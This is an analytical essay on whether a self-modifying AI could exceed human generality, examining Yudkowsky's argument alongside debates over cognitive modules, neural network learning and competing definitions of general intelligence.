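# Specialised brain circuits, general intelligence and self-modifying AI

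## The argument and the terms it uses

According to a long-running argument about artificial intelligence (AI), people are good at the things evolution equipped them to do and weaker at the rest, and an AI able to change its own design would escape that limit. The argument draws on evolutionary biology, cognitive science and computer science. If it is sound, a machine could eventually handle a far wider range of problems than any person can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known short statement of the argument in a few sentences in 2023 on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency.

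When the hosts asked Yudkowsky what "artificial general intelligence" would look like, he answered that people are not fully general. If they were, he said, they would be as good at coding as they are at football, throwing or running, but only some of them are "okay at programming". He said a more general mind would reprogram itself a bit when it met something unfamiliar, and would then be as well suited to the new task as to any other.

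Yudkowsky considered human intelligence more general than that of other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but only a human looks at a beehive and imagines a dam in the shape of a honeycomb. People have also walked on the moon, which he attributed to parts of human intelligence that work in any universe with recurring regularities. For example, steel that is hard on Earth may well stay hard on the moon. He saw generality as a matter of degree, which can be gauged by how much reprogramming or retraining a mind needs before it can do something new. Chimpanzees have less of it than people, and people have less than some machine could have. He feared a machine of that kind whose purposes no human would recognise as good.

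### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky was speaking off the cuff and did not set out his reasoning in steps, so the five premises below are a reconstruction. The wording is not his, and he might object to parts of it.

1. Human skill in a domain (a class of tasks that share a structure, such as recognising faces, speaking or writing computer code) depends on brain circuits that evolution specialised for that domain.
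2. Where people lack such circuits, as they do for programming, they perform worse than they would with them.
3. People cannot build such circuits for themselves.
4. An AI with access to its own design could build them.
5. This ability would make the AI much more general than people are.

The first premise has a long history in Yudkowsky's writing. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described the mind as a "supersystem" of many interdependent parts, with an architecture adapted to the lives of hunter-gatherers. Some parts serve a particular skill, while others do internal work that everything else relies on, much as the heart helps a hunter run down prey by supplying oxygen.

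The same text contains a reason to doubt that anyone is born with a unique circuit for a modern skill. Suppose an eye needed five independent genes, each carried by 20% of the population. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye (0.2^5). An organ that needs many genes to work together can therefore arise only if nearly the whole species carries them. If circuits for thinking follow the same rule, gifted programmers did not inherit a complete circuit for code that everybody else lacks.

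Yudkowsky's more recent work softens this premise. He and Nate Soares discuss human versatility in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk. They point out that people have flown faster than the peregrine falcon and dived deeper than the sperm whale in machines they designed, though their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. They credit this to the versatility of human minds and explicitly rule out special instincts. They also advise judging generality more by how much a mind can learn than by how much it knows. So premise 1 cannot mean that people are helpless wherever evolution gave them no dedicated circuit. At most it means that dedicated circuits make people better, quicker or less prone to error, and the argument then depends heavily on premise 2.

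Premise 2 is hard to test. On the podcast Yudkowsky compared coding with running, but there is no common scale for measuring how good people are at each. The argument instead needs to compare a human programmer with an imaginary one who has the missing circuits, and nobody can observe the imaginary one. Programmers' errors provide some indirect evidence. Methods for proving that a program is correct have existed for a long time, but they take so much effort that most programmers skip them and fix the mistakes afterwards. By contrast, people can see that a cup is about to fall off a table without needing a proof. A supporter of premise 2 would say this is because people have specialised circuits for vision but not for reading code. But programmers may also make these errors because code is hard for any mind of roughly human capacity.

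Premise 3 is plausible only as a claim about the brain's initial layout. Practice changes the brain, so people do build circuits of some kind.

The case for premise 4 rests on a contrast between evolution and engineering. Evolution has no foresight, as Yudkowsky stressed in 2002, and a complex function evolves only if each of its prerequisites was already useful for some other reason. A designer can plan several new parts and install them as one coordinated upgrade. An AI that modified itself could do the same, but only if it understood what it was changing, which is a demanding condition. Access alone is not enough, since a surgeon can reach a patient's brain but cannot give the patient a talent for programming.

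In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept the start of the argument but reject its end. They agree that people adapt well only within the range of tasks that mattered in their evolution, but they conclude that AI should specialise as well. They want researchers to stop pursuing generality and ask how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn.

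### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs in which many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, pass numbers to one another. Antikythera's *Learning*, a book chapter on the subject, has a convenient example in a network that recognises bananas in pictures. Its last unit, the "banana neuron", receives signals from 128 other units and combines them into a weighted average. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the calculation is

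w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈a₁₂₈

Each a is an activation, a number that measures how strongly one unit responds to the current picture. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much that unit's response counts for or against the picture showing a banana. Activations change from picture to picture, but the weights, which store what the network has learned, stay the same.

Training is the procedure that finds good weights. The training program gives the network an example, measures how wrong the answer is, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every weight a little in the helpful direction:

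new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

If the slope for a weight is 3 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.03. Large networks have billions of weights, and training repeats this adjustment over very many examples. Engineers call the method gradient descent.

A network's architecture is how many layers of units it has and which units connect to which. Normally, engineers choose the architecture before training starts, and training does not change it. The learning process consists of the architecture and the rules for adjusting the weights. It is the fixed part of the system, as opposed to what the system learns.

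Every learning process also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. Suppose a learner has seen three points, in which x = 1 gives 2, x = 2 gives 4 and x = 3 gives 6. The rule y = 2x fits all three and predicts 8 for x = 4. The rule y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits them exactly, but predicts 14. The three points are not enough to determine which rule is right. A learner that answers 8 does so because it already preferred simple rules before it saw any data.

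Every learner needs some inductive bias. To support this, Goldfeder and colleagues cite David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best on every possible problem. A method does well on some problems because its assumptions fit them. The theorem limits what "a general mind" can mean, though perhaps less than it first appears, because real-world problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Yudkowsky's remark about steel on the moon describes a very broad inductive bias, the expectation that regularities found in one place will hold in another. A bias towards seeing faces in visual scenes is much narrower. The dispute over human generality is largely about how broad human biases are.

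### Three levels at which a learner can change

That same year, Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, made the most direct criticism of the podcast remarks. He divided every existing learning system, whether human, animal or machine, into three levels.

| Level | In a person | In an AI system | What changes when a child learns to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top: sets how learning works | Genome | Training code, including the architecture | Nothing |
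| Middle: stores what the learner has learned | Connectome | Weights | Connections that link letter shapes to sounds and meanings |
| Bottom: applies it to the present moment | Momentary activity of brain cells | Activations | A different pattern of activity for each word on the page |

The connectome is the complete map of the connections, called synapses, between the cells of a brain. Jain and Lichtman (2026) say that a human brain has trillions of synapses and that many of its cells connect to thousands of others.

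A child who learns to read keeps the genome she was born with, along with the eyes, broad brain regions and rules for strengthening or weakening synapses that it shaped. Learning changes her connectome, and after some years of practice it has connections that call up a printed word's sound and meaning almost at once. Her neural activity, the lowest level, changes from moment to moment as her eyes move along a line, and most of it is gone a second later. A language model (an AI system that learns from text) has the same three levels. Its training code stays fixed while its weights adjust to the text, and after training each new question produces a new set of activations.

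In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope describes how the animals of one generation perform many billions of steps of learning and then die, and everything they accumulated is lost. A literate woman's children, for example, still have to learn the alphabet. Differences in reproductive success only slightly shift the balance of traits in the next generation. Evolution thus works on the top level and has little direct influence on the middle one. Pope allows that genes directly specify a few circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand back from a hot stove. Genes also steer what people learn by determining which experiences feel rewarding.

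Premise 1 is about the top level, where the genome either lays down specialised circuits or strongly favours their growth. Premise 3 is true of that level but false of the middle one, since people cannot rewrite their genomes but alter their connectomes whenever they study. Premise 4 could refer to several acts. An AI might rewrite its training code and train a successor, edit its own weights directly, or leave both alone and write new instructions and tools into its scaffold, the ordinary software around a language model. "Self-modification" covers all of these, and Yudkowsky did not say on the podcast which he meant. People already do something close to teaching themselves with new notes and tools, but no person has redesigned the learning process.

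Pope accepts that evolution biased human learning towards skills that mattered for survival, but denies that this leaves people much more specialised for ancestral problems than for modern ones. He believes that powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data, and that people already reprogram themselves fairly well by choosing what to learn from.

### Two ways to bypass modules

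Writers on this subject often call a specialised part of a mind a cognitive module. They also speak of an AI that could "bypass" the modules evolution gave to people, which can mean two different things.

In the first, the AI builds a new specialisation for each domain it meets. Yudkowsky proposed an example in a May 2000 message, *What is a codic cortex?* The brain's visual cortex processes what the eyes take in, and he meant the codic cortex to be its exact counterpart for computer code. It would detect small features of a program, then middle-sized ones, then large ones, and it would also turn a large feature back into the small ones that make it up. It would not decide what the program should do, just as the visual cortex does not decide where to walk. Such an AI gains generality one module at a time, so its generality depends heavily on how much effort each module takes to build and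 on whether the AI can tell which one it needs.

In the second idea, the AI's learning process is broad enough that nobody has to build in a specialisation for any domain. It uses the same procedure to learn code, chess or chemistry from examples. Such a system does not need to modify its own design, so the argument no longer relies on premise 4, and premise 5 needs other support.

In his early work, Yudkowsky clearly preferred the first idea. In 2002, well before large neural networks came to dominate AI research, he argued against searching for any single essence of intelligence and called neural networks generic but not general. He granted that one could train them on any problem with a smooth enough path to a solution for the computing power available, but he said they were not complete minds.

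The two ideas are also in tension. Evidence that a broad learning process can master programming without a built-in circuit for it would support the second idea and count against premise 2, because it would suggest that people do not need a codic cortex either. It would not refute the premise, since a machine may need far more practice than a human lifetime allows, and a built-in circuit might reduce the amount needed. Such a machine might also still have modules, because training can produce specialised circuits in the weights of a network whose designers put none there, much as learning to read gives an adult brain connections that a toddler's lacks.

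## What counts as a cognitive module

Premise 1 is about specialised brain circuits, or modules, but writers use that word in at least three ways. The philosopher Jerry Fodor meant a fast, reflex-like system that works without using the rest of what a person knows. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, mean any part of the mind with a specialised job. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in 1992 that practice can also produce modules that nobody is born with. These differences matter because a module that a person can acquire as an adult does not limit her in the way an inherited one might.

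### Fodor's modules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the nine features that Fodor listed in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*:

1. Domain specificity: the system handles a narrow class of inputs, such as colours, voices or the grammar of sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whether or not the person wants it to. An English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
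3. Limited access from outside: a listener is aware of what a sentence means, but not of the steps by which her mind worked out its sounds and grammar.
4. Speed: it takes half a second or less. People who repeat speech while listening to it lag only about a quarter of a second behind.
5. Informational encapsulation: it cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers simple classifications such as "dog" or "chair", and leaves theoretical ones such as "proton" to the rest of the mind.
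7. Fixed neural architecture: it has its own brain circuits.
8. Characteristic breakdown: brain damage can disable it and spare other abilities. Some people cannot recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal.
9. Characteristic development: it matures on much the same schedule in everyone, and experience triggers it more than teaches it. Children typically say single words at 12 months and use complex grammar at 24.

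Fodor did not insist on all nine. He counted a system as modular if it had most of them "to some interesting extent", and he gave encapsulation the most weight. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A person can measure the lines and be certain that they match, yet one still looks longer. Her knowledge does not affect the part of her mind that judges length.

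Segall, Campbell and Herskovits found in 1966 that susceptibility to the illusion varies between cultures. Western adults are more prone to it than most others, while hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. Children are often more susceptible than adults of the same culture. What people see while growing up therefore seems to tune the system that judges length, although no adult can switch the illusion off by learning the truth about it. Encapsulation concerns what information a circuit can use at a given moment, which is a separate matter from where the circuit came from, the subject of premise 1.

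Psychologists also disagree about how encapsulated perception is. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word in "The *eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but if the sentence ends with "orange", they hear "peel". They appear to use the sentence's meaning to fill in the missing sound, which a strictly encapsulated speech system could not do. Other apparent cases have turned out to be weaker. People who threw a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who threw a light one. Some psychologists took this as a sign that effort changes what people see. The effect vanished when researchers told people to report only how far away the target looked, so the heavy ball had probably changed their judgement rather than their vision.

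### Functional specialisation

In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), the anthropologist Clark Barrett and the psychologist Robert Kurzban abandoned most of Fodor's list. They argued that a module is a mechanism that natural selection shaped for a particular job and that accepts only certain kinds of information. No single checklist of features would cover skin, livers and hair follicles, but each is specialised for something, and they argued that mental modules vary in the same way. Some may be automatic or encapsulated and others not, depending on the job. A module might even have access to most of what a person knows, just as an internet search engine does one specialised thing but can draw on the entire internet.

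A functional module also does not need its own location in the brain. Barrett and Kurzban compare the brain to a stereo, in which each wire has a specific function but the wires cross and overlap. Cutting a three-inch square out of the stereo would probably not remove exactly one function and leave the others working.

This looser definition makes it easier to explain how people cope with things their ancestors never saw. The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished between a module's proper domain, the inputs it evolved to process, and its actual domain, all the inputs that activate it. A system for seeing objects can also recognise forks and aeroplanes, because they are solid, bounded things like the rocks and animals it evolved to detect. Similarly, Barrett and Kurzban suggest that driving uses an old system for avoiding collisions. Evolved circuits may therefore be useful well outside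 the tasks they evolved for, which already weakens the link between premise 1 and a narrow range of skill.

The definition excludes very little. Barrett and Kurzban concede that every system in the brain is modular in the sense of carrying out specific tasks, and they would rather ask what information each system takes in and what it does with it. That is a reasonable research programme, but the definition makes "people have modules" close to a truism, which cannot show that human abilities are limited.

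### Modules formed by learning

Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a circuit for it, yet a practised reader recognises words about as effortlessly as chairs. Barrett and Kurzban describe several ways this might happen. Reading might use the brain's object-recognition system without changing it. Practice might instead reshape that system so that the same circuits serve both object recognition and reading. Or the developing brain might split off a new module for reading, because letters look alike in certain respects and the reader sees them repeatedly. Karmiloff-Smith made a similar suggestion about heavily practised skills.

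Brain damage can help show whether reading has its own module or shares a system with object recognition. Damage to a shared system should impair both abilities, whereas someone with a separate reading module could lose the ability to read and still recognise a cup or a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists impaired reading and writing among the disorders found in people who are otherwise cognitively normal, which favours a separate module.

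Barrett and Kurzban consider this splitting of modules highly plausible. Early humans depended on difficult skills such as tracking animals and throwing weapons, so selection may well have favoured a capacity to build modules for whatever a person practised most. In their chess example, a grandmaster's chess module might have grown out of a capacity for social strategy, of the kind people use in negotiation or war. Grandmasters need not be good with people, though, because the two skills could have separate modules by adulthood, and a child who spends a lot of time on chess has less time to practise social strategy.

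The same idea answers an objection about genes. Critics such as David Buller and Valerie Hardcastle pointed out that even 40,000 genes could not specify trillions of connections between brain cells, and they doubted that the genome had room for many modules. Barrett and Kurzban reply that modules do not each need their own genes. One developmental process produces millions of hair follicles, and one process might likewise produce many modules. This is a good reply, but it makes premise 1 harder to defend, because the more that modules depend on a general building process, the less reason there is to think that evolution fixed the list of modules in advance.

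### Four test cases

The definitions are easiest to tell apart when applied to particular skills, such as face recognition, reading, chess and using modus ponens. Modus ponens is the rule of logic that lets a person conclude "the grass is wet" from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "it rained".

| Skill | Fodor's module | Functional specialisation | Module formed by learning |
|---|---|---|---|
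| Recognising faces | Mostly fits: fast, automatic, and brain damage can remove it alone | Fits: telling individuals apart was useful to ancestors | Partly fits: people learn each face, but whether they learn the system itself is in dispute |
| Fluent reading | Partly fits: fast and hard to suppress, but it needs teaching | Fits only as a new use or offshoot of an older system | Fits well |
| Chess expertise | Fits poorly: good players also deliberate slowly and draw on wide knowledge | Fits only as an offshoot of an older system, perhaps for social strategy | Plausible, at least for recognising positions |
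| Modus ponens | Does not fit: it applies to any subject | Fits, according to Barrett and Kurzban | Possible, but the form of the rule does not show whether people learn it |

Face recognition looks like the strongest candidate for an inherited module. Yudkowsky used it as an example in 2002, but he also noted a suggestion that the same circuitry helps people acquire any very fine visual expertise. If so, calling it a face-recognition module describes its function too narrowly.

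Fodor and Sperber both considered modus ponens domain-general if it works on statements about any subject. Barrett and Kurzban consider it domain-specific because it accepts only statements of the form "if this, then that". They define a domain by the form of its inputs, whatever their subject, so a domain-specific module can deal with rain, tax law and computer programs. A mind made only of such modules might have an enormous range, so a supporter of premise 1 who uses "domain" in this sense cannot conclude that people are narrow.

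### The case for a mind made of modules

Fodor thought that only perception and language were modular. Massive modularity is the more ambitious view that reasoning, planning and decision-making are modular too. Sperber's *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) traces the phrase to his own 1994 work and calls the thesis "extremist". Peter Carruthers, the philosopher who has defended the idea at greatest length, proposed a milder version in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, describing the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

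Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, made the best-known argument for it in the early 1990s. They argued that a general problem-solver would face too many possibilities, that different problems need different solutions, and that natural selection rewards solutions to the particular problems a species meets. If their argument succeeded, it would establish what premise 1 requires for skills such as programming, which depend on thought as well as perception.

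The claim about possibilities is the most important of these for AI. A creature that plans 20 steps ahead, with 10 options at each step, has 10²⁰ plans to choose from. A machine that examined a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Researchers call this rapid growth in the number of possibilities a combinatorial explosion. Perception and language pose a similar difficulty. Countless arrangements of objects could produce a given pattern of light on the eye, and a child hears too few sentences to settle the grammar of her language. A specialised mechanism avoids the explosion because it already contains information about its problem. For example, a system for choosing food need not consider whether stones are nourishing. Sotala (2012) relies on the same claim in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* when he proposes that an AI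 could design its own modules.

Cosmides and Tooby are right that nothing can search blindly through all the possibilities, but a separate module for each domain is not the only alternative. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected in 2005 that a workable process must consult only part of the available information, but can still have access to all of it. Someone with a library card can borrow any book without having to read them all. A general system could likewise use rough rules to decide where to look. A learner's inductive bias also doesn't have to be specific to faces or food, since a preference for simple rules removes most candidates in any domain where simple rules hold. The combinatorial explosion is therefore a strong argument for having some bias, but a much weaker one for having many narrow biases.

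The claim that different problems need different solutions draws on the same comparison with the body. A heart cannot do the work of a liver, and a good method for choosing a mate is presumably a poor one for avoiding snakes. Samuels replied in a 2000 paper that a mind might apply different methods without having a different device for each, by running a library of specialised programs on a few general problem-solving devices. The comparison with organs leaves this possibility open, because organs have to differ physically to do different jobs, whereas one device can run different programs.

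This reply matters for the argument about self-modification, because people can and do add to their specialisation by learning if it lies in the recipes, but have to wait for evolution if it lies in the devices.

Cosmides and Tooby reasoned that our ancestors repeatedly had to find food, shelter and mates, and that natural selection would have favoured whatever solved each of these problems most quickly and reliably. Some critics distrust such arguments because they infer what evolution built from what would have been useful. James Woodward and Fiona Cowie made a more specific objection to a related argument by Carruthers. Selection can improve a mental module separately only if the module can vary separately, and many traits cannot. For instance, an animal cannot easily evolve a single lung, because the processes that give it two lungs also make the rest of its body symmetrical. Similar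 constraints on brain growth appear to prevent one brain area from changing size without affecting others. Learning quickly about unfamiliar food or weather is also useful to an animal whose surroundings change, so Cosmides and Tooby's reasoning can support a general learning ability too.

### Reasoning that draws on everything a person knows

Fodor argued at length in 2000 against the idea that the mind is wholly modular. One of his objections concerns how information gets to the right module. A mind with one module for triangles and another for squares would need something to determine which module should deal with each shape. That mechanism would have to handle both triangles and squares, so it would be less specialised than either module. Adding more modules would raise the same problem, because something would have to direct information to them too.

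Barrett proposed a solution in 2005, based on enzymes. Many enzymes float in the same fluid inside a cell, and each acts only on molecules that fit its shape, so nothing has to send each molecule to the correct enzyme. Mental modules could draw on a common pool of information in the same way, each responding only to information that fits. Eyes and ears already work like this. Both encounter light and sound, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound. The proposal seems an adequate answer to the problem of delivery.

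It does much less to answer Fodor's main objection, which is about reasoning that draws on everything a person knows. A farmer deciding when to plant may need to consider the soil, the price of seed, her daughter's wedding and a rumour of war. No one could have listed the relevant facts beforehand, since almost any belief can bear on almost any other. Fodor made the same point about science, where a fact from botany could in principle affect a theory in astronomy. He added that people judge an explanation partly by how simple and plausible it is given everything else they believe. An encapsulated module cannot produce such judgements, because by definition it has no access to most of those beliefs.

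Carruthers built into his definition of a module the idea that nobody considers everything. His modules may use some outside information but not all of it, whereas Fodor's can use none. He also suggested that language combines the results of different modules. For example, the sentence "the berries behind the chief's hut are poisonous" combines facts about location, social rank and food.

If modules can be this permissive, Fodor's objection no longer rules out a mind made of them. But the claim that the mind is made of such modules is much less relevant to premise 1, since a module that can consult nearly anything need not confine a person to a few kinds of problem. Fodor also does not need to show that people consult everything. He needs to show only that thinking ranges over many domains and that no one can say in advance which ones, and this is hard to deny. A weakness of his own position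 is that he did not explain how such thinking works, and he joked that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

### The Wason selection task

The most famous experimental evidence for a module in reasoning comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. A person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show X, T, 5 and 8. The experimenter says that any card with an X must have a 5 on the other side, and asks which cards the person must turn over to find out whether any card breaks this rule.

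The answer is X and 8. The X card breaks the rule if there is anything but a 5 on the back, and the 8 card breaks it if there is an X on the back. Turning over the 5 is pointless because the rule allows anything on its back. Most people choose the X, and many add the 5, but few choose the 8.

In 1989 Cosmides reported that people did much better when the rule described a social exchange, in which a person may take a benefit only if she has given something up or met a requirement. These rules had the same logical form as the one about letters and numbers, so a general ability to reason with "if" could not easily explain the improvement. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

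Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug produced a cleverer variation in 1992. Their rule, slightly simplified by Barrett and Kurzban, was "If you have worked for 15 years, then you receive a pension". Gigerenzer and Hug asked some people to take the worker's perspective and others the employer's. The logically correct cards are the same for both groups, but the person who might be cheating is different.

| Point of view | Possible cheat | Cards that would expose the cheat | Logically correct? |
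|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | An employer who withholds a pension that a worker has earned | "Worked 15 years" and "no pension" | Yes |
| Employer | A worker who collects a pension without earning it | "Worked less than 15 years" and "receives a pension" | No |

On average, people's choices shifted with their point of view. Those who took the employer's view tended to check for undeserved pensions, even though the rule as worded does not forbid them. This is hard to explain if a realistic story merely helps people apply logic, because here it led them away from the logical answer.

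Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a rival explanation in 1995. They thought people treat the rule as they would any remark, work out the consequences that seem most relevant in the context, and pick the cards that bear on those. With letters and numbers, only X and 5 come to mind. In a story about pensions, the consequence that matters is that somebody is being cheated, so people pick the cards that would reveal it. On this account, a suitable story should help even if it involves no exchange, and Sperber and his colleagues constructed examples where it did. They were not opposed to modules in general, since Sperber had introduced the thesis of massive modularity a year earlier. Laurence Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby answered in 2000 that relevance alone could not explain all the differences between stories.

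Other researchers looked for a mechanism that brain damage could remove while leaving others intact. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues argued for an inborn, separable mechanism for reasoning about social exchange. The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that people who have difficulty with social exchange have other social difficulties. If he is right, the damaged system does something broader than detecting cheats.

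The pension experiment is good evidence that people treat some content in a special way, but it does not show why. Adults in such a study have spent very little time turning over cards with letters on them, but decades making promises, sharing bills and noticing who fails to pay. That practice could produce a specialised skill without an inherited circuit for catching cheats.

### Whether the dispute is a confusion

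Some psychologists think the debate over modules has lasted so long because the two sides are talking about different things. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) describe the mind at three levels. The intentional level has a person who sees, wants and decides. The functional level has only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level has cells and chemicals. All three descriptions can be true together, just as vanilla ice cream has both a taste and a chemical composition, but it would be a mistake to look for the taste in a drawing of the molecule.

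On one account, Fodor and evolutionary psychologists describe the mind at different levels. Fodor wrote at the intentional level, so when he called vision encapsulated, he meant that it was closed off from what "you" know. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no "you" and no central place in which all of a person's information comes together. Every mechanism takes in some information and not the rest, so at this level none is more encapsulated than another. On this account, critics who attack massive modularity by showing that reasoning is not encapsulated have misunderstood the claim. Fodor took it for granted that the mind has many functional parts, and he wanted to keep the word "module" for something more contentious.

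The philosopher Jonathan Egeland rejected this diagnosis in *Making sense of the modularity debate* (2024). He pointed out that Pietraszewski and Wertz treat massive modularity as a direct consequence of natural selection and call it "boringly axiomatic", but objected that most supporters think modules are both specialised for a job and restricted to a domain, a restriction that evolution does not guarantee. He also observed that several critics care mainly about domain specificity and have little interest in encapsulation. These critics and supporters mean the same thing by "module" but disagree about the mind. Egeland also raised doubts about the interpretation of Fodor, some of whose later writing seems to be about the limits of explanation at the functional level.

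Egeland has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least on premise 1. Pietraszewski and Wertz are right that findings about encapsulation reveal little about functional specialisation, and distinguishing the two would have prevented many fruitless arguments. But premise 1 depends on how much of human thinking relies on circuits that serve only one domain, which is a factual question whether or not we use the word "module".

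### The notion that premise 1 needs

Premise 1 requires a circuit that serves a fairly narrow domain, comes more from evolution than from practice, and makes people better at the relevant skill than they would be without it. The circuit doesn't have to be encapsulated. The argument would be unaffected if a circuit for recognising faces could draw on a person's political beliefs.

Fodor's modules come close to meeting these conditions, but he found them only in perception and language. He believed that scientific thinking and planning a program rely on systems not specialised for any domain. Someone who accepts his whole account should therefore accept premise 1 for seeing and hearing, but doubt it for much of what programmers do. Massive modularity would extend the premise to thought, but all the general arguments for it have serious gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds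 little evidence from brain damage for modules in higher-level thinking.

Functional specialisation is easier to defend but supports the argument far less, because a module in this loose sense may be learned, in which case it does not show a fixed limit. For example, a programmer with ten years' experience may have a module for reading code that she lacked as a student.

A defender of premise 1 could still look for a limit in the process that builds modules. Barrett and Kurzban suppose that a new skill's module branches off from an evolved one, but only if the new task resembles something the older module accepts. Reading can develop because letters resemble objects closely enough. Other tasks may not resemble anything an evolved module accepts, and people might remain clumsy at them however long they practised. This claim is weaker than premise 1, and the existence of specialised circuits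 in adults is not enough to establish it. Its defender would have to find a skill that people practise intensively for years without becoming fluent, and then show that the obstacle is a missing circuit rather than the difficulty of the task.

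## Whether human intelligence is general

Even a mind made only of modules could handle a vast range of problems. Premise 5, that a self-modifying AI would be much more general than people, is about that range. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what "general" means, because people are already fully general by some definitions and no physical machine could be by others.

### Four meanings of generality

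In everyday use, a general mind is one that can already do many different things. An ordinary adult can cook a meal, cross a busy road, follow a quarrel and fill in a tax form. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use this sense of "general". In 2025, for example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AI counts as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and skill.

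The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for what the learner already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If one student reaches a given standard at chess after 100 games and another after 10,000, the first shows more intelligence, unless she already knew a similar game. A system therefore cannot earn a high score just by practising everything in the test, and Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC with this in mind.

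An AI can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience.

A third meaning of "general" comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Given the right rules, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time could follow the same rules, so in principle she can compute anything computable, as can a laptop with unlimited memory.

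The most demanding definition of general intelligence requires good performance in every environment that a computer could simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this standard in 2007 and called it universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Legg and Hutter did not use humans as the standard because they considered human intelligence "far too limited".

### Legg and Hutter's formula

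Universal intelligence is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent being tested, which can be a person, an animal or a program. Each μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to what the agent does and gives it rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so a simple environment has a small K.

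An environment's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. An environment that takes 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that does perfectly in the 3-bit environment and fails everywhere else scores 0.125, while an agent that fails there but does perfectly in ten different 10-bit environments scores only about 0.01. Real environments need far longer programs, but success in those with simpler rules still counts for more.

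Nobody can calculate this score for a person, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find the shortest description of each one. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they would have to overcome practical difficulties to turn their definition into a test. The definition's value is mainly theoretical, because it gives a precise meaning to "intelligent in general" without mentioning people.

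### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said in an interview on the AI podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that there was no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion.

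Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". He conceded that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problems it is learning, but said that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

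Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied in a February 2026 paper. They deny confusing the two ideas and argue that people have neither kind of intelligence, because people cannot act intelligently in all computable environments or adapt to every computable task. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it were, they say, limits on memory, time and attention would leave people able to handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

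Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong if taken literally. Being able to carry out any procedure doesn't imply being able to discover it, and no computer program can learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone can write a second program that runs the first and always produces the opposite digit. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the first program gets every digit wrong. If the brain is a computable system, as Hassabis supposes, the same limit applies to people. The limit hardly matters in practice, however, because the sequence is highly contrived and there is no reason to expect anything like it in nature.

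The reply to Hassabis also has a weakness. Goldfeder and colleagues say people can adapt only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but they do not say where that range ends. If it includes calculus and aircraft design, it is so wide that calling people specialised tells us little. If it excludes them, people can adapt to tasks they did not evolve to do, and the claim is false.

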